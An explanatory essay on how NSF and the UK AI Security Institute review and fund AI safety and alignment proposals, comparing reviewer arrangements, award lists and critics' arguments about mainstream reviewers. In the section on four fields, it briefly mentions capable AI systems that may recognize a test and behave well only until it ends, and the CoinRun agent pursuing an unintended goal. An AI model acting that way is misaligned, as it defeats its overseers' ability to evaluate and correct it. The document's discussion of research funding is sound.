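# Who reviews AI safety proposals at public funders, and how reviewers' expertise affects what is funded

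## How public funders review proposals, and what alignment research is

Public funders of research usually ask outside experts, most of them established academics, to judge proposals, and use their advice to decide which projects to pay for. This is called peer review. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, calls its version merit review.

Public funders have recently begun to support research on AI safety. This includes alignment research, which is work on making AI systems, especially future and more capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. Some critics argue that reviewers come largely from mainstream machine learning, fairness and formal methods, and that they undervalue alignment proposals and applicants from safety organizations outside universities. Funders often keep reviewers' names confidential, so there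 is little direct evidence and the critics' claim remains a hypothesis. Testing it requires knowing who makes which decisions in a grant review and what researchers in each field consider good work.

### One proposal's path through NSF

Suppose a small nonprofit laboratory in the United States answers an NSF call for proposals, seeking money to study AI systems that learn a goal their developers did not intend. NSF staff first check that the laboratory is eligible and its proposal is complete. Each call sets its own eligibility rules. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), for example, was open to universities and nonprofit research laboratories, and did not list companies. Staff return incomplete proposals without review. Since December 2025, they may also return proposals with too little content to judge, under NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and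 Procedures Guide* (2025).

The proposal then goes to a program officer, the NSF employee who picks the reviewers, runs the review and recommends awards. Under the general procedure NSF published in 2023, the program officer reads the proposal and usually sends it to three to ten experts outside the agency. Ideally, some know the proposal's subfields closely, others know the wider area, and the group includes people from different types of organization. Applicants may suggest reviewers or name people they would rather avoid, but the program officer can disregard both lists.

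The choice of reviewers therefore depends largely on which subfields the program officer sees in the proposal. The officer could classify a study of unintended goals as reinforcement learning, robustness or software verification. It seems, then, that an officer could follow the guidelines faithfully and still assemble a group with no alignment specialist, meaning a researcher whose main work is alignment.

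The number of reviewers is usually near the low end of the range. According to NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023), about 69% of proposals that year went only to a panel, a group of reviewers who discuss and rank a set of proposals together. These proposals had a mean of 3.8 reviewers each. Another 23%, with a mean of 4.8 reviewers, went to both a panel and ad hoc reviewers, outside experts who review in writing without joining the panel. Ad hoc reviewers alone judged 6%, again with a mean of 3.8. One reviewer supplied roughly a quarter of the outside advice on a typical proposal.

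That share may have grown since. In December 2025, NSF lowered the minimum from three reviews to two, one of which may come from its own staff. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memorandum to staff, attributed the change to a smaller workforce and the backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. It allowed the internal review only in rare cases when two outside reviews don't arrive. McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that some critics think the change will make NSF worse at choosing the best proposals. The effect on alignment proposals is hard to predict. With only two reviewers, one who doubts the whole field provides half of the advice, but a program officer who knows the field also has more room to act on that knowledge.

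Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives a summary rating against two criteria. Intellectual merit is the potential to advance knowledge. Broader impacts are the potential to benefit society and contribute to specific, desired outcomes. For both, NSF asks reviewers to consider five questions, here in shortened form:

1. Could the work advance knowledge, and could it benefit society?
2. How far does it explore creative, original or potentially transformative ideas?
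3. Is the plan well reasoned and well organized, with a sound rationale and a way to assess success?
4. How well qualified is the person, team or organization?
5. Does the team have adequate resources?

The question about original ideas should help a young field. The critics worry about the questions on the plan and the team. Researchers who lack an agreed measure of success will find it harder to offer a way of assessing it, and a nonprofit with few academic publications may look weak on track record, the past work reviewers use to judge whether a team can deliver. Whether reviewers actually mark such proposals down is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the wording of the criteria.

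In a survey in the National Science Board's *Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), 96% of respondents found the intellectual merit criterion clear, but only 53% said the same of broader impacts. The Board, which oversees NSF, still judged the criteria appropriate and sufficient, though it noted a common perception that broader impacts are secondary. This could matter for proposals on frontier risks, which are severe harms from the most capable AI systems, including loss of human control. Much of the argument for funding such work is the size of the harm it might prevent, which reviewers would consider mostly under broader impacts.

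After the written reviews, the panel normally meets to discuss the proposals and summarize its advice. Program officers could already decline a proposal without discussion because of low written scores, and the 2025 memorandum strongly encouraged them to do so. It also announced that they could recommend an award without discussion, and that panelists could no longer ask to discuss a proposal that the program officer had set aside. A panelist who thinks colleagues have misunderstood an unfamiliar proposal may now have no chance to tell them so in a meeting.

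Reviewers advise the program officer, who recommends which proposals to fund. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* lists factors beyond the reviews that the agency may weigh when putting together a set of awards, including a different approach to an important question, risky work that could bring a large advance, and the need to build capacity in a new and promising area. A sympathetic program officer could use any of these to support an alignment proposal with mixed reviews. The division director normally gives the scientific approval, and a grants officer then checks finances and policy and makes the award. An organization with no active NSF award in the previous five years may face additional review at this stage. Many nonacademic safety organizations (nonprofits or companies outside universities whose main work is AI safety research) are probably in that position, for reasons unrelated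 to reviewers' opinions of them.

The applicant receives the reviews with identifying details removed, plus the panel summary if a panel met. The public can request funded proposals, but NSF does not release reviewers' names or identify declined proposals, so outsiders have to infer both.

Other public funders follow much the same sequence. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), at least three members of a review group write critiques of each application and score it from 1 to 9, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The group generally discusses the better-scoring half of applications, and all its members then give a final score. Staff consider the scores, critiques and the institute's priorities, and propose which applications to fund.

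NSF's rules may change again. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed giving political appointees the power to approve grants, among other changes. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (Van Deelen, 2026) reported in November that NSF had dropped its plan to follow that proposal. FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 biological and biomedical societies, welcomed NSF's revised draft of its next grants guide because the draft reaffirms the established merit review process. NSF has also announced pilot changes meant to accommodate unconventional proposals, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding*.

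### Four fields and one problem

In its 2023 call, NSF included "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted researchers to prevent. A simple example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran skilfully past it to the end of the level. It was still competent, but it was pursuing something other than the coin. Researchers in four fields could each claim this problem as theirs, but they would use different methods and accept different things as a solution.

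Researchers in machine-learning robustness study whether a system keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data, either by accident or because an attacker has altered them. Typically, a classifier *f* that gives input *x* the correct label *y* is defined as robust within a distance ε if *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every change δ no larger than ε. A good result is either a higher score on a shared benchmark that holds up against attacks designed for the new method, or a proof that no change below a given size can alter the answer. A robustness researcher would say that the CoinRun agent encountered a shift in its data, and would naturally respond by varying the coin's position in training and measuring success on levels the agent has not seen.

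Fairness researchers study how a system's errors and benefits are distributed across groups of people. They define measures of fairness, such as equal false-positive and false-negative rates across groups, and prove which measures a system can satisfy at the same time. They also audit systems in use, and a good audit documents a disparity, traces its cause and tests a remedy. A bad proxy is their equivalent of the unintended goal. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted medical costs, although its purpose was to find medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so at a given risk score Black patients were considerably sicker. A fairness researcher would want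 to know who chose the proxy and who was harmed by the mistake.

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to study systems. Its practitioners write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, and then prove that the system meets it under stated assumptions or find a counterexample. A good result is a proof that a machine can check, or a technique that makes it possible to prove things about larger systems. For CoinRun, the specification might be that the agent touches the coin before the level ends, in every level of a defined class. A verification tool would search for a level where the agent fails to do this, and should find one for this agent. The approach depends on being able to state the goal precisely, which is easy for touching a coin and very hard for "be helpful to the user".

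Alignment researchers would start from the training levels, where running to the coin and running to the right earn the same reward, so the developers could not have inferred from good scores which goal the agent had learned. Moving the coin exposes the difference, but somebody had to think of moving it. The field is more concerned about systems whose goals nobody can list in advance, and which may be able to recognize a test and behave well until it ends. Alignment researchers accept several kinds of result, though they disagree about how much each is worth: a reproducible demonstration of a failure, a method that finds a wrong goal colleagues deliberately planted in a model, a way for people to supervise a system more capable than they are, or an argument that makes a vague danger precise.

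The boundaries between these fields are loose, and many researchers work in more than one. Still, a sound proposal in one field could look poor to a reviewer from another. A robustness reviewer might see the study of unintended goals as distribution shift under a new name, and a formal-methods reviewer might ask where the specification is. Either objection could be fair or could miss the point of the work, and it would be difficult to tell which from the score alone.

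### Why some call the field preparadigmatic

Some alignment researchers explain such misunderstandings by calling their field preparadigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science rests on a paradigm, an achievement so convincing that researchers take their problems and standards from it. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each build the subject from their own foundations and pay attention to different facts. Kuhn's examples include optics before Newton. Once a field has a paradigm, most scientists solve puzzles within it and largely agree on what a solution looks like, so peer review is presumably easiest then.

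The case for calling alignment research "pre-paradigmatic" is fairly straightforward. The systems that worry the field most do not exist yet. Research programs start from different assumptions about how such systems will work, and people in one program sometimes think that complete success in another would make little difference. No benchmark is generally accepted. But Kuhn described his cases in hindsight, knowing that a paradigm had arrived, and nobody can know this of alignment. The label can also excuse weak proposals, since applicants with weak and promising proposals alike may cite it to explain why they have not specified their methods.

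The description also fits some alignment work much better than the rest. Conceptual alignment work uses argument, definitions and mathematics to reason about systems that may not exist, such as what it would mean for a capable agent to accept correction. Empirical alignment work runs experiments on current models. A machine-learning reviewer can judge an experiment by familiar standards (sensible comparisons, enough data, reproducible results) and may doubt only whether the findings will carry over to later models. Far fewer of these standards apply to a conceptual proposal. Problems can move from one kind of work to the other. Three years before the CoinRun experiment, Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that a trained system might acquire a goal different from the one used to train it. If the critics are right, mainstream review should disadvantage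 conceptual proposals more than empirical ones.

### The hypothesis in two parts

The critics' claim combines two hypotheses that need separate tests.

Mainstream reviewers are academics from established fields, such as machine learning, fairness or formal methods, who do not work on alignment. They rate alignment proposals lower than the proposals' quality warrants, and funders support less alignment research as a result. Low scores alone would not establish this, because the proposals might be weak. A difference between the scores of mainstream reviewers and alignment specialists would not show which group had judged better. For the claim to hold, the scores must also have changed the awards, since program officers can depart from the reviews.

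The same reviewers rate applicants from nonacademic safety organizations lower than university applicants who propose work of similar quality, and fewer of them win awards as a result. A comparison of the two groups' award rates has to separate the effect of reviewers' judgments from the effects of eligibility rules, financial checks and the decision to apply.

Reviewers could resist conceptual alignment work without resisting outsiders, or the reverse. A professor with a long publication record who proposed conceptual alignment work would face resistance only because of the subject, while a nonprofit that proposed a conventional robustness benchmark would face it only because it is an outsider.

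## Who reviewed and who won in public AI safety programs

The critics' claim is easiest to examine where a public funder has reserved money for AI safety and published some information about the winners. NSF ran one such program in 2023 and 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and funds research on their risks, has since run two. Outside reviewers seem to have had much more power in one of AISI's programs than in the other.

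### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF planned to spend $20 million on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, half in each of two years. The program was for research on guaranteeing the safety of systems with machine-learning components, such as self-driving vehicles and medical software. NSF listed four program officers: Jie Yang from Information and Intelligent Systems, Anindya Banerjee and Pavithra Prabhakar from Computing and Communication Foundations, and David Corman from Computer and Network Systems.

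Program officers choose NSF's reviewers, so their backgrounds matter. The call lists the four officers' divisions but not their research fields, and a division is only a loose guide to an officer's field. The three divisions roughly cover artificial intelligence and how people use computers; theory, software and formal methods; and networks and computer systems. Alignment has no division of its own. An officer looking for reviewers would probably start with researchers already known in the division, most of whom would be mainstream reviewers. This is an inference from how NSF is organized, and the officers may well have looked further.

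Neither the call nor the award announcement says how many reviewers the program had. One routine rule could have reduced the number of specialists available to review. Applicants had to list everyone connected with a project, including unpaid collaborators and members of its advisory committee, and NSF staff used the list to help choose reviewers and avoid conflicts of interest. This matters more in a small field than in a large one, because the people best able to review a proposal may be applying themselves or advising someone who is. Because reviewers' names are confidential, nobody outside NSF can tell how often the rule kept specialists from reviewing.

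Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI, gave NSF $5 million for the program, a quarter of the planned budget. Open Philanthropy and its partner in the program, the foundation Good Ventures, could only observe the review, while NSF managed the process and decided on the awards. NSF also barred employees of both organizations from taking part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

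The two partners did, however, have access to the proposals, the reviews with names removed, and the panels' summaries. Unlike other outsiders, they may therefore know what reviewers wrote about any alignment proposals that NSF declined. A summary of those comments would test the critics' claim far better than a count of awards, though confidentiality might prevent anyone from publishing one.

NSF announced 11 first-round awards worth $10.9 million, slightly more than the nine awards and $10 million it had planned for the year. The table below sorts the awards by main subject, based on each project's title and the short summary in NSF's announcement.

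| Organizations | What the project studies | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin-Madison | Detecting data unlike the data used in training | Unfamiliar data |
| Princeton University | A supervisor that monitors robots and intervenes when needed | Autonomous and physical systems |
| Virginia Tech; University of California, Berkeley | Learning-based power systems during rare events | Autonomous and physical systems |
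| University of Michigan; Arizona State University; The Ohio State University | Safety guarantees for a form of reinforcement learning | Safe reinforcement learning |
| University of Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with precise safety constraints | Safe reinforcement learning |
| Harvard University | Assurances that generative AI keeps to its intended behavior | Generative AI |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign; University of South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected obstacles | Autonomous and physical systems |
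| University of Pennsylvania; University of California, Berkeley | Balancing safety against data collection in unknown environments | Autonomous and physical systems |
| University of Virginia | Stress tests for autonomous-vehicle software | Autonomous and physical systems |
| University of Nebraska-Lincoln; Augusta University Research Institute | Safety assessment and verification of autonomous systems | Autonomous and physical systems |
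| UCLA; University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Checking and enforcing constraints on what AI programs generate | Generative AI |

Six of the 11 projects concern autonomous or physical systems, two concern reinforcement learning, two concern generative AI and one concerns unfamiliar data. The number that count as alignment research depends on the definition. Only Harvard's project and the one from UCLA and Illinois would meet a fairly strict definition, under which a project must aim to keep a generative or general-purpose AI system to its intended behavior or to human values. Only Harvard's title refers to the long term, and none of the summaries mentions loss of human control. Most of the projects would meet a looser definition that includes any project aiming to keep a learning system within limits its developers set. The summaries are very short, so reading the full proposals might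 move a project or two between categories.

None of the 11 projects is plainly devoted to the competent pursuit of unintended goals, the failure seen in CoinRun, although Harvard's comes close.

The awards went to fourteen universities and Augusta University's research institute. None went to a nonacademic safety organization, although nonprofit research laboratories could apply.

This looks like what the critics would predict, but it would also be the result if few alignment researchers or safety nonprofits had applied. The following identity shows how much depends on the applications:

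(alignment awards ÷ other awards) = (alignment applications ÷ other applications) × (alignment success rate ÷ other success rate)

Under the strict rule, the left side is 2 ÷ 9, or about 0.22. If half of all applications were on alignment, alignment applicants would have succeeded about 22% as often as everyone else. If 5% were on alignment, or one for every 19 others, alignment applicants would have succeeded about four times as often as everyone else. Because NSF's announcement includes no count of applications, the 11 awards are consistent with either a severe disadvantage or a strong advantage for alignment applicants.

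The 11 awards also cover only one of two rounds. NSF set a second deadline for January 2024 and planned about nine more awards, with another $10 million, for that year. It has since archived the program. Second-round awards could change the balance considerably, since each first-round project accounts for nine percentage points.

### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI's first grant program instead addressed how society can withstand the failure or misuse of AI in areas such as hospitals, financial markets and transport. It offered seed grants of up to £200,000. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 300 applications came from universities, businesses and nonprofits in the UK and abroad.

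Two existing public funders led the evaluation: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mainly supports university research, and Innovate UK, which mainly supports business. Both belong to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's national research funding agency. More than 150 external reviewers cut the applications to a shortlist of 82, which an expert panel then judged on merit and potential impact. Siân John, a member of EPSRC and the chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the panel. AISI made the final selection of 20.

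The announcement does not identify the other panelists, the external reviewers, or who recruited them. EPSRC and Innovate UK presumably did the recruiting, since they led the evaluation, and they probably drew on academics and industry specialists they already knew. If so, this program is the closest to the arrangement the critics object to. AISI, a specialist government institute, made the final selection, which the critics might welcome as a safeguard. But AISI could choose only among shortlisted proposals, so it could not have funded a strong alignment proposal that outside reviewers had already rejected.

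AISI published the project leads, organizations and title for each of the 20 awards, so it is possible to count them. Here each project has one main subject, judged from its title and the institute's description of the portfolio:

- Ten concern the use of AI in particular sectors, workplaces and institutions, such as clinical care, courts and high-hazard industry. One of these, on "resilience and accountability", has a title too vague to classify with confidence.
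- Four concern the behavior of AI agents, including how they compete and cooperate and whether they can safely operate a computer.
- Three concern privacy or the security of AI infrastructure.
- Two concern disinformation and the reliability of information.
- One concerns alignment. It is a University of Oxford project on hard choices, and it appears to be the one AISI describes as an attempt to improve decision theory so that AI systems make "safer and more aligned choices".

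Some of the four agent projects could count as alignment under a broader rule. Even if all four did, three quarters of the awards would still be for work other than alignment. One would expect this from a resilience program, whoever reviewed the proposals.

Universities were the first-named organization on 17 of the 20 projects. The other three were the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI), the research center of the government's Health and Safety Executive, and Newtons Tree, a clinical AI company. Several universities had partners outside academia, including two robotics and maritime firms. None of the organizations listed on the 20 projects works mainly on AI safety research. The outsiders that won had knowledge of a particular industry or public service.

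### The Alignment Project

UK AISI announced the Alignment Project in July 2025 as a fund of more than £15 million for research on alignment and on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Government bodies, companies and philanthropic funders contributed. AISI's *How to apply* invited applications from researchers at any university, start-up, nonprofit or independent team in the world, subject to financial and legal checks.

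Applicants began with a short form, which UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited to 500 words for the problem and the proposed work, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five earlier outputs relevant to the project. These could be preprints, patents or products as well as formal publications, and this flexibility probably helped people who had done serious work outside universities.

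AISI published five criteria for judging the forms, and a proposal had to satisfy all of them:

1. It is relevant to the fund's objectives and defines its problem well.
2. It is feasible, with clear objectives and methods, a realistic budget and timetable, and a plan for likely risks.
3. It is innovative, going beyond incremental improvements to existing work.
4. It is actionable, with tangible outputs and a way for others to use them.
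5. The team and its resources are likely to deliver, judged partly on expertise, experience and track record.

These overlap considerably with NSF's questions. AISI also told prospective applicants that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. So a program designed for alignment research also judged proposals on whether they had a well-reasoned plan and a qualified team, the standards that worry critics when NSF applies them. The people applying them at AISI may have been very different from NSF's reviewers.

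According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), staff would first check eligibility, then pass the forms to AISI research sponsors, who would assess their quality against the five criteria. Each shortlisted applicant would then spend three or four weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor suited to the subject. The sponsor could help to narrow its scope, strengthen the methods, anticipate risks and correct the budget.

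AISI does not name the sponsors. They were probably mostly alignment specialists, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes how the institute's own alignment team helps shape projects. AISI's Challenge Fund, a smaller program for research on AI safety and security, also pairs shortlisted applicants with research sponsors, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias", because a researcher who has spent weeks improving a proposal is likely to want it to succeed. An independent panel was to review the full applications and make recommendations, and a selection board was to decide. Under the published rules, each funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

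UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published with the results in February 2026, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, a shortlist of 101 and 60 awards. It describes the final judges as "expert reviewers and a moderation board", which may be new names for the panel and the selection board. It does not give their names or number. It also does not identify who carried out the first assessment, so this account of the research sponsors' part in that stage relies on the plan AISI published in August 2025.

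Applications closed on 10 September and applicants were to hear the outcome a week later. If AISI kept to this timetable, its reviewers got through more than 100 forms a day. The forms were short and several people presumably shared the work, but the reviewers can't have spent long on most of them. Specialists may need less time to see the point of an unfamiliar alignment proposal, but they may also be quick to dismiss an approach they have already decided against.

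#### Advisers and companies

UK AISI names seven expert advisers. Five are professors: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Shafi Goldwasser of the University of California, Berkeley, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Andrea Lincoln of Boston University and Marcelo Mattar of New York University. The others are Sydney Levine, a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind whose entry is marked "TBC", and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonacademic safety organization.

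AISI says these advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, but does not describe them as reviewers. The distinction matters because Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the awards. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first quality review onward. The list of advisers, which includes established academics and a leader of a safety organization, is some evidence of whose ideas shaped the program, but not of who scored the proposals.

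It is also unclear whether the companies in the coalition influenced which projects were funded. Anthropic was among the original backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. OpenAI gave £5.6 million (about $7.5 million). According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said that its money did not influence how the fund selects projects and would only allow more of the vetted ones to go ahead. That would make OpenAI's position similar to Open Philanthropy's at NSF. But the rules allowed funders in the coalition to do their own scoring, and AISI's announcement does not mention whether any of them did.

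#### The 60 awards

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the 60 projects in eight countries, compared with 42 countries among the applicants. AISI says that they span fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Its announcement links to a list of awardees but contains no breakdown by subject or type of organization, and describes only three projects:

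- LawZero is building what it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. The developers train the checking component to have as little agency as possible.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to alignment and control. They are studying, for example, how the choice of what an AI system remembers or forgets might shape its behavior.
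- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a trained model will be like.

AISI chose these awards to illustrate the range of its portfolio, so they can't support an estimate of any group's share. They do show that a nonacademic safety organization could win, but LawZero is not typical of such organizations. Its founder is one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, and few reviewers would have doubted his track record. The other two awards went to teams led by professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. A program with specialists inside the funder still supported established academics, including some from economics, a field far from alignment.

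#### The missing second round

In February 2026 AISI said that applications for a second round would open that summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said this in March. By August the project's website listed applications as closed, and AISI called a similar program in 2026 "unlikely", though it expected to run other academic grant programs.

The website may also contain the explanation. In February, AISI described £27 million as the total funding available for alignment research. According to the August version, AISI had already awarded more than £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round, an average of roughly £450,000 each. If that is accurate, the first round used up the whole fund. The British government plans to give AISI an additional £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an October article in The Straits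 Times, but it is unclear whether any of this will pay for research grants.

### Why the British programs are not an experiment

The two British programs might seem to test the critics' claim, since AISI ran both within a couple of years. In one, a large group of outside reviewers screened the proposals first, while in the other AISI's own research sponsors were to do so.

The overall success rates were almost the same. At most 7% of applicants won a Systemic AI Safety Grant, and at most 7.5% won an Alignment Project award. Both figures are upper limits because AISI gives only minimum numbers of applications. The Alignment Project is dedicated to alignment and has specialists on its staff, yet it turned down more than nine in ten applicants. A low success rate is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are hostile to the field, since it may only mean that there are many more proposals than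 grants.

The programs differ more in where the rejections happened. In the Systemic AI Safety Grants, external reviewers made about 78% of the rejections when they cut more than 300 applications to 82. In the Alignment Project, the cut from more than 800 applications to 101 accounts for about 94% of the rejections. If AISI followed its plan, its own research sponsors made nearly all of the rejections, and the outside experts saw only proposals the sponsors had already approved and helped improve. This first cut gets less attention than the final panel, but it is important for understanding how reviewers' expertise affects funding.

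But the difference in reviewers came with several other differences, any of which could account for the awards.

Scope is the most obvious. One of the 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants was for alignment, while the Alignment Project was entirely about alignment and control. We can't infer anything about reviewers from this gap, because UK AISI asked for different research in each program. Within the Alignment Project's subject, AISI also said it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". Economists and mathematicians may have done well because AISI wanted to recruit them, and some people already working on alignment may have done badly for the same reason. Specialists who judge alignment proposals have their own preferences, which don't necessarily favor existing safety organizations.

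The applicants were different too. The Alignment Project offered up to £1 million per project, and sometimes more, which was at least five times the maximum in the earlier program. It was also explicitly about alignment, so it probably attracted many more alignment researchers. AISI has not broken down either group of applicants by field or type of organization in its announcements. Without those figures, the identity used for NSF's awards is inconclusive here too.

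The absence of nonacademic safety organizations from the NSF and Systemic lists is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each award had a one-in-ten chance of going to such an organization, independently of the others. A list of 11 awards would then contain none about 31% of the time, and a list of 20 about 12% of the time. Both lists would contain none only about 4% of the time, so the true chance was probably lower than one in ten. But it could have been low because few such organizations applied, because their proposals fit the calls poorly, or because reviewers marked them down.

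AISI funded 59% of the shortlisted proposals in the Alignment Project and 24% in the Systemic AI Safety Grants. These rates are not a reliable measure of how lenient each panel was, because AISI researchers had spent weeks helping to improve the proposals that the Alignment Project's panel read. The Alignment Project's fund also grew from £15 million to £27 million between the call and the announcement, which presumably allowed AISI to support projects it would otherwise have declined.

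Adding NSF to the comparison makes the effect of reviewers even harder to isolate, because its program was in another country, began two years before the Alignment Project and excluded companies. To isolate that effect, a funder would need to have mainstream reviewers and alignment specialists score the same proposals independently. None of the three programs appears to have done this.

### What the funders disclose

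Rejected NSF applicants can quote their reviews. Unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project received no individual feedback, apart from sponsors' help for those on the shortlist. Complaints about mainstream reviewers may therefore be easier to document than complaints about alignment specialists, even if both groups make mistakes equally often.

Other public funders, including the European Research Council and the European Union's Horizon Europe program, have their own procedures, which can't be inferred from these three programs. Canada's CIFAR, a research organization, appears in AISI's documents as a backer of the Alignment Project, but this doesn't show who reviews proposals for CIFAR's own programs.

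The table covers what the three programs' calls, guidance and award announcements contain.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | Systemic AI Safety Grants (AISI) | Alignment Project (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers | Program officers | Not stated; EPSRC and Innovate UK led the evaluation | Not stated; AISI assigned the research sponsors |
| Number of reviewers | Usually three to ten per proposal; no total | More than 150 external reviewers; size of panel not stated | Not stated |
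| Reviewers' names | Withheld | Panel chair only | None; seven advisers named |
| Criteria | NSF's two general criteria and four for this program | Merit and potential impact | Five, explained in detail |
| Applications | Not stated | More than 300 | More than 800, from 466 institutions |
| Shortlist | No shortlisting stage | 82 | 101 |
| Awards | 11 in the first round, with organizations and summaries | 20, with project leads, organizations and titles | 60, with a linked list and three descriptions |
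| Feedback to unsuccessful applicants | Full reviews without names | Not stated | None, except sponsors' help to shortlisted applicants |
| Role of outside funders | Observers with access to proposals and anonymous reviews | None mentioned | Could score applications by their own criteria; OpenAI says its money had no influence |

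## The case that mainstream reviewers disadvantage alignment proposals

The critics argue mostly from how review is likely to work in a field without agreed standards, because award lists can't show whether mainstream reviewers mark alignment proposals down unfairly. The critics were making this argument before NSF had an AI safety program.

In January 2022, NSF was asking the public to suggest topics for its Convergence Accelerator, which funds research on a few chosen topics. Murphy (2022), in *Action*, urged people worried about AI risk to propose AI safety. A commenter called Larks objected that NSF might choose reviewers with prestigious qualifications but no deep understanding of the problem. Larks expected the grants to go largely to academics in related fields who could relabel their research as safety.

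The first awards for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which NSF announced nearly two years later, seem to fit this prediction, since all went to academic institutions and more than half concerned autonomous or physical systems. But Larks had also predicted that good safety researchers would avoid NSF because it was slow, while private funders offered quick decisions and simple forms. If they did, the awards may partly reflect who applied rather than how reviewers judged the proposals. It is also unclear how much existing work applicants redescribed as safety research, since a project on safe robots was presumably about safety before NSF offered money for it.

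The critics' argument about reviewers has four steps:

1. Alignment has no reliable signal of progress, such as a clinical trial or an accepted benchmark.
2. Without such a signal, reviewers fall back on the standards of their own fields.
3. Those standards reward problems that researchers can already measure or prove things about.
4. The people who win grants become the next reviewers and apply the standards under which they won.

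If all four steps hold, the bias can arise without anyone being hostile to alignment, and it should grow with each round of funding.

### The median researcher

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has made a version of this argument on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the field. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), he reported that private funders were running short of money. When a commenter suggested public funding, Wentworth replied that he would rather have no funding. Another asked how $100 billion a year could lead to less progress, and he answered with a comparison to cancer.

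Suppose cancer research starts out much like other medical research, and then a politician declares war on cancer and greatly increases its funding. Citing a chart of clinical-trial pass rates, Wentworth thought it plausible that if cancer funding were then cut by a factor of ten, cancer trials would pass about as often as trials in other areas, and patients would benefit about as much as before. That would mean most of the extra money had been funding research that didn't help patients.

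He then added what he calls the "median researcher" problem, which is that ideas spread through a field according to what its typical researchers find convincing, regardless of what its best researchers think. In psychology, he argued, the best researchers knew enough statistics to recognize bad studies, but the typical ones didn't, so bad studies flourished. If most people in a field do useless work, they gradually stop judging success by usefulness, and they then decide who gets the next grants. Wentworth expected that if the field received $100 billion a year, projects that were about alignment only in name would grow to more than 90% of it. Alignment researchers have nothing comparable to the clinical trials that can correct cancer researchers.

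The cancer comparison depends on a very large gap in pass rates. If the number of trials falls in proportion to funding, trials would have to pass ten times as often to produce as many successful treatments after a tenfold cut. If they passed three times as often, 70% of the successes would be lost. Cancer trials may also fail more often because cancer is harder to treat, and Wentworth himself noted that research projects don't correspond one-to-one with trials. His imagined budget is also about ten thousand times what NSF planned to spend each year on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, so there is little risk of a flood of the kind he describes at the present scale.

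Wentworth's argument differs slightly from the critics' because his median researcher works in alignment, or claims to. By his reasoning, a panel of typical alignment specialists would have the same fault as a panel of typical machine-learning professors. The remedy would be unusually good reviewers, and somebody would have to identify them.

Wentworth also describes a different harm. When a commenter asked him to name research that public funding would have prevented, he called it the wrong question. He retold a folk tale in which a farmer ties a ribbon to the tree where a leprechaun's gold is buried, then returns to find a ribbon on every tree. On this view, good research may still get funded, but newcomers and outside decision-makers can't find it among the bad. This could be true even if mainstream reviewers never rejected a good alignment proposal. Wentworth expected public money to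 do harm overall mainly because he thought it would speed up work on making AI more capable. Leaving that aside, he was unsure whether a large amount of public money would help or hurt.

Wentworth later restated the idea in *The median researcher problem* (2024), and commenters raised several objections. Some thought influence in science is too unequal for the median researcher to matter much, or that the heads of laboratories matter more. Another said median engineers copy the best ones because the best ones build visibly better things. One remembered a researcher who knew that work in the field rested on shaky foundations but saw no way to change how the field worked, which suggests that bad incentives can do the damage even when researchers understand the problem. Another distrusted any theory that explains why outsiders fail to recognize the genius of one's own group.

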